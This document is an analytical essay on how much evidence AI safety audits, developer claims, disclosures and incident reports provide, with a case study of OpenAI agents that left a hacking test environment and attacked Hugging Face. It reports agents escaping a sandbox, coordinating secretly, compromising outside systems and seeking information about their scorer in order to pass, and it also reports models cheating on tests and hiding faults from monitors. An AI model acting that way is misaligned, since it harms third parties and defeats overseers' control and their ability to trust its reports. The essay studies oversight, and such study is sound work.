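Even when an audit meets the 5% target, a system that passes has more than a 5% chance of being faulty. Of 100 systems with these risks, 40 have a fault that got past the company's controls. The auditor misses five of those and, if there are no false alarms, also passes the other 60. Five of the 65 systems that pass are faulty, or 7.7%. To lower that share to 5%, the auditor would need a hit rate of about 92%.

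All three factors are harder to estimate for AI than for accounts. Financial auditors can draw on long records of past errors, while AI developers change their systems every few months and have no comparable record of how often serious faults arise. Control risk depends on how often a company's monitors miss concealed misbehaviour, and the vulnerabilities that METR and Redwood found are a reason to doubt that such monitors are reliable. Detection risk is hard to estimate from planted faults because they may not resemble natural ones.

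Multiplying the average rates also understates the risk if the company and the auditor tend to miss the same faults. Suppose half of all faults are well hidden. The company's controls miss 90% of the hidden ones and 10% of the rest, while the auditor misses 24% and 1%. Their average miss rates are still 50% and 12.5%, but the audit risk is 8.7% instead of 5%, because most of the faults that reach the auditor are well hidden. A model that can detect when it is being observed could produce this pattern.

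Auditors also distinguish two levels of assurance. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute, and the auditor states the conclusion positively, for example that the accounts give a fair picture. Limited assurance requires less work, often mainly interviews and analysis of the figures, and the auditor reports only that nothing came to their attention to suggest a material error. International auditing standards define both levels in words, without fixed probabilities.

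An AI auditor who uses the negative wording, "nothing came to our attention", reports a clean result without saying what share of faults the search would have found. That share could be 90% or 10%. Apollo's assessment of OpenAI includes the positive claim that training did not incentivise subversion. To endorse that claim with reasonable assurance, Apollo would need to see enough of the training process to make an undiscovered incentive improbable. If Apollo searched only one part of the process and found no such incentive, that would support at most limited assurance about that part.

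### What embedded evaluators may see and publish

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company and use some of its internal systems. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four pilot agreements, whose terms differ considerably. The table draws on the assessors' announcements and on OpenAI's terms as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

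| Assessor | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly subvert controls, and whether anyone would detect it | Six people for four months, with selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | Two reports, in which OpenAI may request redactions |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | METR may publish, subject to agreed terms |
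| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks with a handful of models, their unedited written reasoning and selected tests | A report on released models only |
| Goodfire | How models work internally during training | Embedded researchers using Goodfire's own analysis platform | Some findings, though mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen run, but OpenAI acknowledged that the scope is narrower than METR proposed in October. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports that METR proposed access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have. METR and OpenAI have also preliminarily agreed on a broader assessment of the monitoring system, but not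 yet on its scope.

The agreements give the assessors much more than public access. For example, Transluce can read models' unedited reasoning, which AISI could not do when it tested GPT-5 for sabotage. But Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says this access is not comparable to an employee's. According to Von Arx, none of the four assessors has access to Slack, the messaging tool OpenAI's staff use. As thezvi points out, the agreements also include no check on whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI could therefore break those commitments without affecting the result of any of the four assessments.

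Apollo may speak about confidential matters only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) adds that OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

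Publication restrictions limit what outsiders can infer from an audit, even when the assessor has seen everything. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. Its public report will contain no findings about them whether they are safe or dangerous, so the lack of findings isn't evidence either way (it has a likelihood ratio of 1). The OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the full findings.

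Redactions are less damaging when readers know about them. Apollo and Transluce may explain how restrictions affected their conclusions, and Transluce will report which requests for more access OpenAI declined. METR and Redwood had weaker rights in the summer pilot. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Both evaluators expected more transparency in future evaluations.

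In December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said publicly that OpenAI was treating one part of one model's training as the entire scope of the assessment. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, replied that this was only the initial access and that Meinke had misrepresented it. He said that the assessors had access to the company's largest training run so far, including its transcripts and monitors, that they were in contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that neither side has publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused.

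Both accounts could be accurate, since the largest training run is still one stage in the training of one model. Nightingale's researchers expect Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. If Apollo sees only training records, that would be the right result for the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, because those records don't show how staff later used the models.

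Anthropic announced in mid-September that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture will be embedded in the company with employee-like access. According to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI шукає загрози у власному ШІ*, Anthropic has also given METR researchers employee-level access. Such access would let evaluators test more claims about the company than OpenAI's pilots do, but what the public learns will depend on what the evaluators are allowed to publish.

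### Payment, independence and the OpenAI dismissals

An auditor with full access may still have reasons to look less hard or to soften the report. Accenture has a partnership with Anthropic to evaluate its AI systems, but it also works with another part of Anthropic to promote the company's AI tools to businesses. NPR found that neither company addressed this potential conflict in its press release about the partnership. The evaluators might still do excellent work, but an outsider who reads a favourable report from them has to allow for the possibility that an unfavourable one would have lost Accenture business.

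Evaluators who take no fees can also depend on developers. Transluce accepts no payment for its pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and approves the staff who take part. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees apart from free computing power and access to unreleased models, but it has disclosed that these give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies. Goodfire's position differs because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi considers this close to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

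*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. The paper cites the collapse of the energy company Enron as a warning. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from the company and overlooked signs of fraud. At 0.05% of AI-related capital spending, each of the largest AI companies at the time would have contributed about $10 million to $50 million. The plan would also rotate assessors after a set period and give them a protected channel for reporting interference.

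Paying auditors from a common fund would stop a company from rewarding or punishing its own auditor through fees, but the company would still control access, which Koivula and Tlaie treat as a separate requirement. The auditor would have to negotiate with the company over which records to see and which staff to interview.

In October 2026, it emerged that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, and whether staff feel free to speak became a public dispute. Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*, which relays reporting by AFP and the Wall Street Journal, gives both accounts. OpenAI accuses the three of passing on sensitive information, including to an outside review group, without following proper procedures. In a letter to the board, the researchers maintain that they acted within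 their duties and that their dismissal frightens their remaining colleagues. An OpenAI executive replied that the company does not fire employees for raising concerns.

The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right, but the dismissals could make interviews less informative either way. Suppose ten employees know about a serious problem and each has an independent 20% chance of mentioning it to an auditor, so the auditor hears about it 89% of the time. If staff never report problems that don't exist, the auditor is 0.11 times as likely to hear nothing when the problem exists as when it doesn't. If fear of dismissal cuts each employee's chance to 5%, the auditor hears about the problem only 40% of the time, and this likelihood ratio rises to 0.60. If the company approves only interviewees who don't know about the problem, the ratio is 1, however many of them the auditor interviews.

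## How much weight an unverified claim carries

Even the most thorough audits feasible today rely partly on what the developer tells the auditor, and the public often has only the developer's own report. A developer's claim is evidence, and its weight depends on how likely the developer would be to make it if it were false.

Suppose a developer announces that it found no dangerous capability in a model. It would announce this with probability 0.98 if the model lacks the capability, and with probability 0.6 if the model has it. The likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.98, or 0.61, so the announcement provides 0.71 bits of evidence against the capability. A reader who initially thought there was a 10% chance that the model has the capability would lower that to 6.4%. If penalties and outside checks cut the 0.6 to 0.1, the ratio becomes 0.10, or 3.3 bits, and the reader's probability falls to 1.1%.

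A false announcement can be an honest mistake, so punishing lies does little to improve a claim that rests on weak tests. The figure of 0.6 could arise because the developer's tests miss the capability half the time, and the developer conceals it in a fifth of the cases where the tests find it (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2). Penalties that ended all concealment would still leave 0.5, for a ratio of 0.51. Getting down to 0.1 would require tests that find the capability at least 90% of the time.

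These probabilities are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often AI developers would make false safety claims. An assessor can still work with a range. If the 0.6 could be anything from 0.3 to 0.9, the ratio lies between 0.31 and 0.92. A company would write that it takes safety seriously whether or not it does, so that statement has a ratio of about 1. Repeating a claim in a blog post, a system card and a Senate hearing doesn't add to its weight, since a developer willing to make it once would probably repeat it.

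### Checked, checkable and uncheckable claims

An assessor can sort a developer's claims by whether anyone has checked them, and whether anyone could.

| Claim | Example | How it should enter an assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Checked | An outside group tested the model before release | As evidence, with the likelihood ratio of the check |
| Checkable but unchecked | The model refuses 94% of the requests in a public test set | At a discount, based on how likely the developer would be to claim this falsely |
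| Uncheckable by outsiders | The model did badly on a private test of bioweapons knowledge | As a stated assumption if the conclusion depends on it, otherwise not at all |

Outsiders can't check many claims that look checkable. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a position paper addressed to an AI conference, lists what an outsider needs to evaluate a claim like the 94% refusal rate: the prompts, the judge's protocol, the exact model version and the scoring rules. Developers typically withhold the prompts and omit the instructions given to human raters.

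Treating a claim as a stated assumption means making the conclusion conditional on it. In the earlier example of a million agent sessions, an auditor could report that the upper bound is 1% if the company's records are complete and 6% if up to 5% of the sessions are missing. Readers can then decide whether to believe that the records are complete.

A stricter rule would ignore every unverified claim. In support of such a rule, Brundage and colleagues say that outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", given how that approach has worked in other industries. One objection is that the rule discards information. In the earlier example, a clean result from an audit with a 60% hit rate lowered the probability of a fault from 10% to 4.5%. Adding the developer's announcement, with its likelihood ratio of 0.61, would lower it further to 2.8%. A regulator that permits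 release below 3% would then allow the release only if it counted the announcement.

The objection is correct as a point about inference, because an assessor who knew that the ratio was 0.61 should use it. But if the developer would have made the announcement with probability 0.98 in either case, the risk is still 4.5%. The 2.8% figure is also too low if the two sets of tests miss the same faults. And if an unverified claim can lower a developer's assessed risk, the developer has more reason to make false claims and less reason to pay for a check. The strict rule is therefore better for making decisions than for forming beliefs. The assessor can publish both figures, but a release should not depend on the difference between them until someone has checked the claim.

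Ignoring unverified claims makes no sense when the claim is an admission. Suppose a developer would report cheating on tests with probability 0.4 if its model cheats, and with probability 0.01 if it doesn't. The report then multiplies the odds that the model cheats by 40. An assessor who ignored it would discard much better evidence than most audits provide.

### What silence shows

Developers also choose what to leave out. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that, under certain conditions, if a firm could prove any good news it had but stays silent, buyers can infer that its news is bad. Suppose firms' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. If buyers assumed that silent firms had the average score of 50, every firm above 50 would publish. The remaining silent firms would average 25, so those above 25 would publish too. This continues until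 only a firm with a score of 0 has nothing to gain by publishing.

*Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) states the main condition, that the firm can prove any true claim. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) lists three known reasons the process can stop early: publishing may be costly, buyers may be too naive to draw the inference, or buyers may not know whether the firm has any evidence.

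The last of these comes from *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985), which tries to explain why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts even when releasing it wouldn't affect the firm's future earnings. Suppose a quarter of the firms in the example have never run the safety test and can't prove that they haven't. The process then stops at a score of about 33. Half of the silent firms are untested and average 50, while the other half scored below 33 and average about 17. Together they average about 33, so a firm that scored 30 looks better if it says nothing.

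The same reasoning gives a likelihood ratio for a result that is missing from a system card. Suppose a developer publishes all its good results and none of its bad ones, and there is a 75% chance that it ran a particular test. A bad result would always be missing, but a good one would be missing only if the test wasn't run, which has a 25% chance. The absence therefore has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favor of a bad result. If there is only a 20% chance that the developer ran the test, the ratio is 1.25. Developers also withhold good results for legitimate reasons, such as keeping dangerous details secret. If this developer withholds half of them, the ratio of 4 falls to 1.6.

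A published comparison can be missing too. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, examined reports on three models from spring 2025. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's scores on chemical and biological tests only with those of earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts from other papers, Gemini had beaten the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. (On one test the experts had faced a harder version.)

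The omission made the results look less worrying, but it is weak evidence that Google meant to hide anything. The same report gave confidence intervals for a virology test, while the other two developers reported their results on that test without them, so developers evidently leave things out for reasons other than bad news. Readers could infer more from an omission if developers had to state whether they had run each test on a standard list, because someone could then disprove a false claim that a test was not run.

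### Publishing the best of several tests

A developer can also run several tests and publish only one that came out clean. If a system has a fault and each of k independent tests has a hit rate of q, then

chance of at least one clean result = 1 − q^k

The table shows how quickly this erodes the evidence when each test has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Tests run | Chance that a faulty system has a clean result to publish | Likelihood ratio of the published result | Weight of evidence |
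|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.11 | 3.2 bits |
| 5 | 41% | 0.41 | 1.3 bits |
| 10 | 65% | 0.65 | 0.6 bits |
| 27 | 94% | 0.94 | 0.1 bits |

A reader who sees only the published test can't tell which row applies. Suppose the developer ran five tests, four of which found the fault, and published only the clean one. The five results together would multiply the odds of a fault by about 11,000, but a reader who took the clean result to be the only one would divide those odds by more than nine.

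The last row matches a real case. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that one leading developer tested 27 private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, and published the top scorer. The developer wanted to choose a variant and rank highly rather than hide a fault, but picking the best of 27 results inflates a score in the same way.

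Selective reporting misleads readers less when tests tend to agree. If all the tests catch and miss the same faults, a system that fails one will fail the rest, and the developer gains nothing by running more tests. Kaur recommends that developers register their harm categories, sampling plans and decision criteria before testing. Registration solves the problem only if readers can also see which registered tests never produced a published result.

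### What developers' reports contain

All of these calculations require the number of tests and the number of failures. Kaur's preliminary review covered nine documents on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, from GPT-4 in 2023 to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and found only one result with both numbers. None of the documents included the information about correlated prompts that a reader needs to interpret such a result. Kaur plans to publish the full review separately, and it may not describe the reports developers wrote in 2026.

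Readers can't tell how uncertain a percentage is without the sample size. If a model refuses 94% of the 400 prompts in HarmBench, the 95% interval for its harm rate on such prompts is roughly 4% to 9%. If the developer used only 50 of them, the interval is roughly 1% to 17%.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each of 28 criteria. Reed and colleagues applied it to three reports from spring 2025. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. No test in the Claude Opus 4 report did better than 11 of 23, and none in the Gemini report did better than 5 of 19.

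These scores are low for reports that Reed and colleagues chose partly because they were unusually detailed. All three reports came out before the standard, so the developers weren't breaking a promise to follow it. McCaslin and Righetti had also helped write STREAM, although two analysts graded most tests independently and the developers could dispute the grades.

No report met seven of the criteria. None gave an example question, a full account of the elicitation, or the results that would have led the developer to change its conclusion. The last omission matters most to a reader who wants to know whether the developer has ruled out a danger. If the developer would have claimed to have ruled it out whatever the test showed, the claim has a likelihood ratio of 1.

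Governments have begun to ask for some of the same details. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department (ISED), asks evaluators to state the test's purpose, the system's configuration and possible sources of error.

Outside checks have shown that an accurate figure can still mislead. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to troubleshoot laboratory protocols. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran a harder version in which the model must identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. This result contradicts the conclusion readers would naturally draw from OpenAI's accurate figures, that o3 was no better at virology than o1. The single-answer version may have been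 too easy to tell the models apart.

Test conditions also explain a gap between two scores for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on a test of general knowledge. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) measured 58.9%, compared with a published figure of 66.7%. They attribute the difference to prompting, because they gave the model no worked examples, whereas the published figure came from giving it five. Without that detail, a reader might have concluded that the published figure was false.

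Some outside checks agree with the developer. For example, METR and OpenAI both reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated. But OpenAI had reason to admit the cheating, since outside testers were likely to find it.

### Checking a claim without revealing secrets

A developer who shares a model's weights risks losing control of a valuable product, and evaluators also have reason to keep their test questions secret. If the questions are shared, they could end up in the training data, which would make later scores meaningless. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models.

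One solution is a secure enclave, a protected mode of a computer chip that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The manufacturer builds a secret into each chip, and the chip uses it to sign a fingerprint of the software it is running, producing a signed statement called an attestation. The developer and the evaluator each check that the fingerprint matches the code they agreed on before sending in the model and the questions.

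*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced that Google DeepMind had tried double-blind evaluation on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, tested the model with prompts that no model had ever processed, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts. The evaluations used PySyft, software developed by the nonprofit OpenMined. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the answers.

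The pilot still required some trust in Google. Rewriting all of the model's software with publicly available components would have taken too much work, so AVERI had to accept some code it could not inspect. Outsiders also can't rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its fingerprint, and a Google service signs and verifies the attestation. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker don't collude against them, which is less reassuring when the cloud provider also owns the model under test.

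Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at under 5%, based on a figure from the chip maker NVIDIA, and found that legal agreements and code review were the main bottleneck. Their paper gives no safety scores for Gemini, so the pilot provides evidence only about the method.

An attested result applies only to the copy of the model in the enclave. Schnabl and colleagues' design uses a public log to link the result to fingerprints of the model, the test code and the test data, and users can later confirm that their answers come from the same model. The prototype ran on ordinary processors and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 without the enclave and $0.12 on a graphics processor. The prototype therefore cost about 48 times as much as the graphics processor. The paper's summary gives a ratio of 21.7, but that compares the two set-ups without an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues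 expect an overhead as low as five times with newer hardware.

Memory limits also required testing a compressed copy of the model, which scored 51.4% on the general-knowledge test where the full model scored 58.9%. The enclave can prove that the developer made the compressed copy from the full model, but not that the two are equally safe.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a way to give auditors selected signals from inside a model without revealing its weights. The secure enclaves this requires are ready for use, but the software to extract the signals exists only as a design, so auditors who need more than the model's answers will have to wait. NIST announced in *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has signed an agreement with OpenMined to research private evaluation methods.

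Cryptographic proofs remove the need to trust a chip maker. The developer publishes a commitment to the model's weights, which fixes them without revealing them. It then attaches a proof to each answer, which anyone can use to check that the committed weights produced that answer. But the proofs take a long time to make. *DiFR* (2025) extrapolates from zkLLM, a system of this kind, and estimates that proving one 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters would take about 18 days, plus 23 days of preparation.

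Newer methods save time by checking only part of the computation, so they prove less. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that reveals the calculations along selected paths through the network. Song's method in *FlashProve-Next* (2026) checks a random sample of the steps.

| Method | Time to make a proof | Time to check it | What it covers |
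|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, on Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds | 2.4 seconds | One full pass through the model |
| *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* | Milliseconds | 12 milliseconds | Selected paths |
| Song, on a model with 0.6 billion parameters | 450 seconds | 10 milliseconds | A random sample of steps |

Song's method is meant to catch companies that save money by secretly serving a cheaper model. At its default settings, a company could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens in every answer, and still pass. That is far too lenient for a safety test, where replacing a few words could turn a harmful answer into a refusal. Lowering the limit to 10% would make a proof take about 6.6 times as much work and would still allow small edits. The paper is a preprint by one independent researcher, who acknowledges these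 limitations.

Enclaves and proofs can establish that a particular model gave particular answers, but not that the questions would have exposed a fault or that the model behaved as it would in real use. In the example at the start of this section, a guarantee of honest reporting would improve the likelihood ratio only from 0.61 to 0.51, because the developer's tests would still miss the capability half the time. A developer could also run many attested tests and publish only the best results, unless a public log records every run.

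### A model's statements about itself

A model's description of its own faults is also an unverified claim, and training can change it directly. In AuditBench, such training cut some models' rate of confession from about 51% to 2%. If a model without the fault never confesses, one denial provides about 1 bit of evidence against the fault before that training (a likelihood ratio of 0.49), but only 0.03 bits after it (0.98). An auditor who doesn't know how the developer trained the model can't tell which figure applies. Some of the AuditBench models also made false confessions. Models describe their completed work more accurately, but still make mistakes. GPT-5.4's rate of misstating or inventing tool results in use works out at about one response in 480. The rate is probably higher among responses that report a tool's results, because the count includes responses in which the model used no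 tools. Auditors can check many of these statements against the logs, which is better than taking the model's word for them.

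## What an incident report establishes

A developer's logs can also show that something has already gone wrong. One verified incident proves that the behaviour can happen. To estimate how often it happens, a reader also needs to know how many times people used the system and the reporting rate (the share of incidents that someone notices and reports).

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they showed that such agents can escape a test environment. But we can't infer from the attack alone whether agents escape in one experiment out of ten or one out of a million.

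### How much silence rules out

The number of reports depends on three quantities:

expected reports = harm rate × uses × reporting rate

If incidents are independent, the rule of three applies to zero reports as it does to a test run with no failures, and the 95% upper bound is:

harm rate ≤ 3 / (uses × reporting rate)

Suppose people use a system 100 million times, one in a thousand incidents is reported, and no reports arrive. The upper bound on the incident rate is then 3 in 100,000 uses, or about 3,000 incidents in total. Ignoring the reporting rate would give a bound of 3 in 100 million, or only three incidents.

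A reporting rate can easily be as low as one in a thousand, because people have to notice a harm, trace it to the AI system and then report it. If they notice 20% of the harms, trace 10% of those and report 5% of the ones they trace, the rate is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05, or one in a thousand. Some harms leave nothing to notice, such as a wrong answer that the user goes on believing. Their reporting rate is zero, so a lack of reports puts no upper limit on how often they occur.

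A lack of reports is also weak evidence for distinguishing between two specific harm rates. In the same example, a system with a harm rate of 1 in 100,000 would produce one report on average and none 37% of the time. The likelihood ratio of no reports for this system versus one that never causes harm is 0.37, which gives 1.4 bits of evidence for safety. If only one incident in 10,000 led to a report, the ratio would be 0.90, or 0.14 bits.

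If one report arrives, the best estimate is 1,000 harmful uses, with a 95% interval from about 25 to 5,600. This interval assumes the reporting rate is known, which it seldom is. If the rate could be anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, the best estimate ranges from 100 to 10,000.

### Estimating what two databases have missed

Comparing two incident databases can show roughly how many incidents are in neither. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from counting animals. Suppose one database lists 40 incidents and another lists 30, with 6 in both. The second database contains 6 of the first one's 40, or 15%. If it catches 15% of all incidents, its own 30 entries imply a total of 30 / 0.15, or 200. In general,

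estimated total = (entries in the first × entries in the second) / entries in both

Together, the two databases contain 64 different incidents, so about 136 of the estimated 200 would be missing from both. The estimate is very rough because the databases share only six entries. A standard correction for small samples lowers the estimated total to about 181, with a 95% interval from roughly 80 to 280.

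The formula assumes that an incident in one database is no more likely than any other to be in the second. This assumption is doubtful if the editors of both rely on the same news stories. Suppose there are 1,000 incidents and newspapers covered 60 of them. The first database includes 24 of those 60 and 16 of the other 940, while the second includes 15 of the 60 and 15 of the others. We would expect the databases to share about six incidents, nearly all from the newspapers. The formula would again give about 200, a fifth of the true number.

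Other problems make the estimate too high. Databases that specialise in different countries or kinds of harm will share few entries even if together they miss very little. Editors may also describe the same event so differently that nobody matches the two entries. If that happened to two of the six shared incidents, the estimate would rise from 200 to 300. A third database makes it possible to test for some of these patterns, but no comparison can count incidents that none of the databases could have included.

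### When reporting changes and risk doesn't

NASA has collected voluntary safety reports through the US Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. It warns users not to infer from these reports how common a problem is. The number of reported events of a given kind shows only that at least that many occurred.

A change in reporting can also look like a change in safety. Recorded errors by US air traffic controllers rose by 53% between the 2009 and 2010 fiscal years, from 1,234 to 1,887. The Federal Aviation Administration attributed the rise to a new programme that encouraged controllers to report their own mistakes. But the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that errors rose by 39% at the centres that handle traffic between airports, where software had detected them automatically for years. Better reporting was therefore unlikely to explain the whole increase.

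AI developers could make the same kind of comparison by running one automated search, with unchanged settings, over their logs from each period. A rise in what that search finds would be much better evidence of growing risk than a rise in announcements.

Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies of drug safety reporting in 2006 and found that a median of 94% of side effects went unreported. The middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%, so even within that half the reporting rate varied ninefold, from 2% to 18%. An assessor therefore can't apply one drug's reporting rate to another.

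Reporting can also change as a product ages. In 1984, J. C. P. Weber described how reports about several anti-inflammatory drugs rose until about two years after launch and then declined, without a matching decline in prescribing. A 2014 study of 62 newer drugs mostly didn't find this pattern, so no standard curve would correct for it. New AI models could attract a similar burst of attention, since journalists and researchers test them most heavily in the weeks after release.

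Counts of AI incidents can change long after the year they cover. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual report that uses the AI Incident Database, reported 123 incidents for 2023 in its 2024 edition. The next edition reported 233 for 2024 and called this a 56.4% increase, which implies that the 2023 count had grown to 149. Comparing 233 with the original 123 would have given an 89% increase.

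Kevin Paeth and colleagues reviewed more than 750 entries in the same database in 2024. They found that some incidents don't fit neatly into separate entries and that uncertainty about causes and the extent of harm is unavoidable. For example, an editor has to decide whether a hundred similar deepfakes are one incident or a hundred. Editors of two databases can decide this differently without either being wrong, but then the databases' totals aren't comparable.

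A developer's disclosure policy can also change how many incidents become public. According to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, OpenAI published a framework on 16 September 2026 that commits it to lean towards disclosing incidents "even when significance is uncertain". If this doubles the share of incidents it discloses, the public count will double even if its agents behave exactly as before.

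### The Hugging Face incident

The attack began during a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym, in which each agent must exploit a specified software flaw. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the company had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. Agents that were supposed to have no internet access got online and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

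Evidence from two companies connects OpenAI's agents to the attack. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI told it that the agents were probably responsible. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also seen the name of one of OpenAI's servers during its own investigation. These matches would be very unlikely if OpenAI's agents had played no part.

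The figures for the attack's scale come from an outside investigation by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that roughly 700 of them joined the attack.

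Even these detailed counts don't give a harm rate for the models in ordinary use. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If that means between 20,000 and 100,000, the 700 attackers were 0.7% to 3.5% of them. But over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined it. An agent's chance of taking part therefore depended heavily on whether it had found the others.

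The 700 decisions were also far from independent, because one agent's discovery led hundreds of others to join. For estimating how often such attacks start, the episode is closer to one observation than to 700. The test also contributed to the episode. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets cannot be exploited in the way the task requires, and the agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually received one of these impossible tasks.

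### What rested on OpenAI's data

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth. They analysed about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited written reasoning, and a copy of the message board. They had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and could not query the model responsible for most of the attack because OpenAI had blocked access to it. OpenAI chose the dates, selected the transcripts with keyword searches and attested that it had not redacted them.

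Wijk and colleagues could partly check this by picking 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the agents that had written them. They estimate that the agents in their transcripts wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages. This is good evidence that OpenAI had not left out a large group of agents that used the board. It is much weaker evidence about agents that communicated elsewhere, and the investigators found a small amount of communication on other services.

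The investigators relied on OpenAI's word for some claims. OpenAI attested that nothing critical to the incident happened between 26 June and 6 July, but the investigators saw only one transcript from that period. OpenAI also told them that the main model was a research prototype it did not intend to release.

The agreed scope left out events before 26 June and after 13 July. OpenAI's own report describes some of these, including agents leaving each other notes from May onwards and compromising more of OpenAI's systems on 19 July. The outside report therefore can't confirm or refute OpenAI's account of how the behaviour began or how far it went. It also did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse. According to The Decoder, METR had argued that independent investigations should examine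 root causes and acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They analysed the data using free computing from OpenAI worth about $400,000. They stand by their findings, but acknowledge that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected how they drafted and redacted the report.

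OpenAI words several negative findings as "no evidence". For example, it has no evidence that its agents' use of exposed Hugging Face credentials in late May was connected to the July attack. Its report doesn't estimate how often the search would find such a connection if one existed, so readers can't tell how strongly the finding counts against one.

### What investigators inferred about motive

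In late July, Fortune (2026) reported the first public explanation, that the agents had been looking through Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass their test. Wijk and colleagues later found that the agents already had a way to work out the answers. The agents mistakenly believed an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers, so many looked for information about the scorer.

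To estimate how common this motive was, the investigators had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hour. The classifying agents found that 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. They identified the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%.

These percentages are much less certain than the number of messages. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to inspect the classifications in detail, and they found the two motives hard to separate. The analysis also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attacking agents. The researchers noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. An agent's written reasoning may also omit some of what caused its behaviour.

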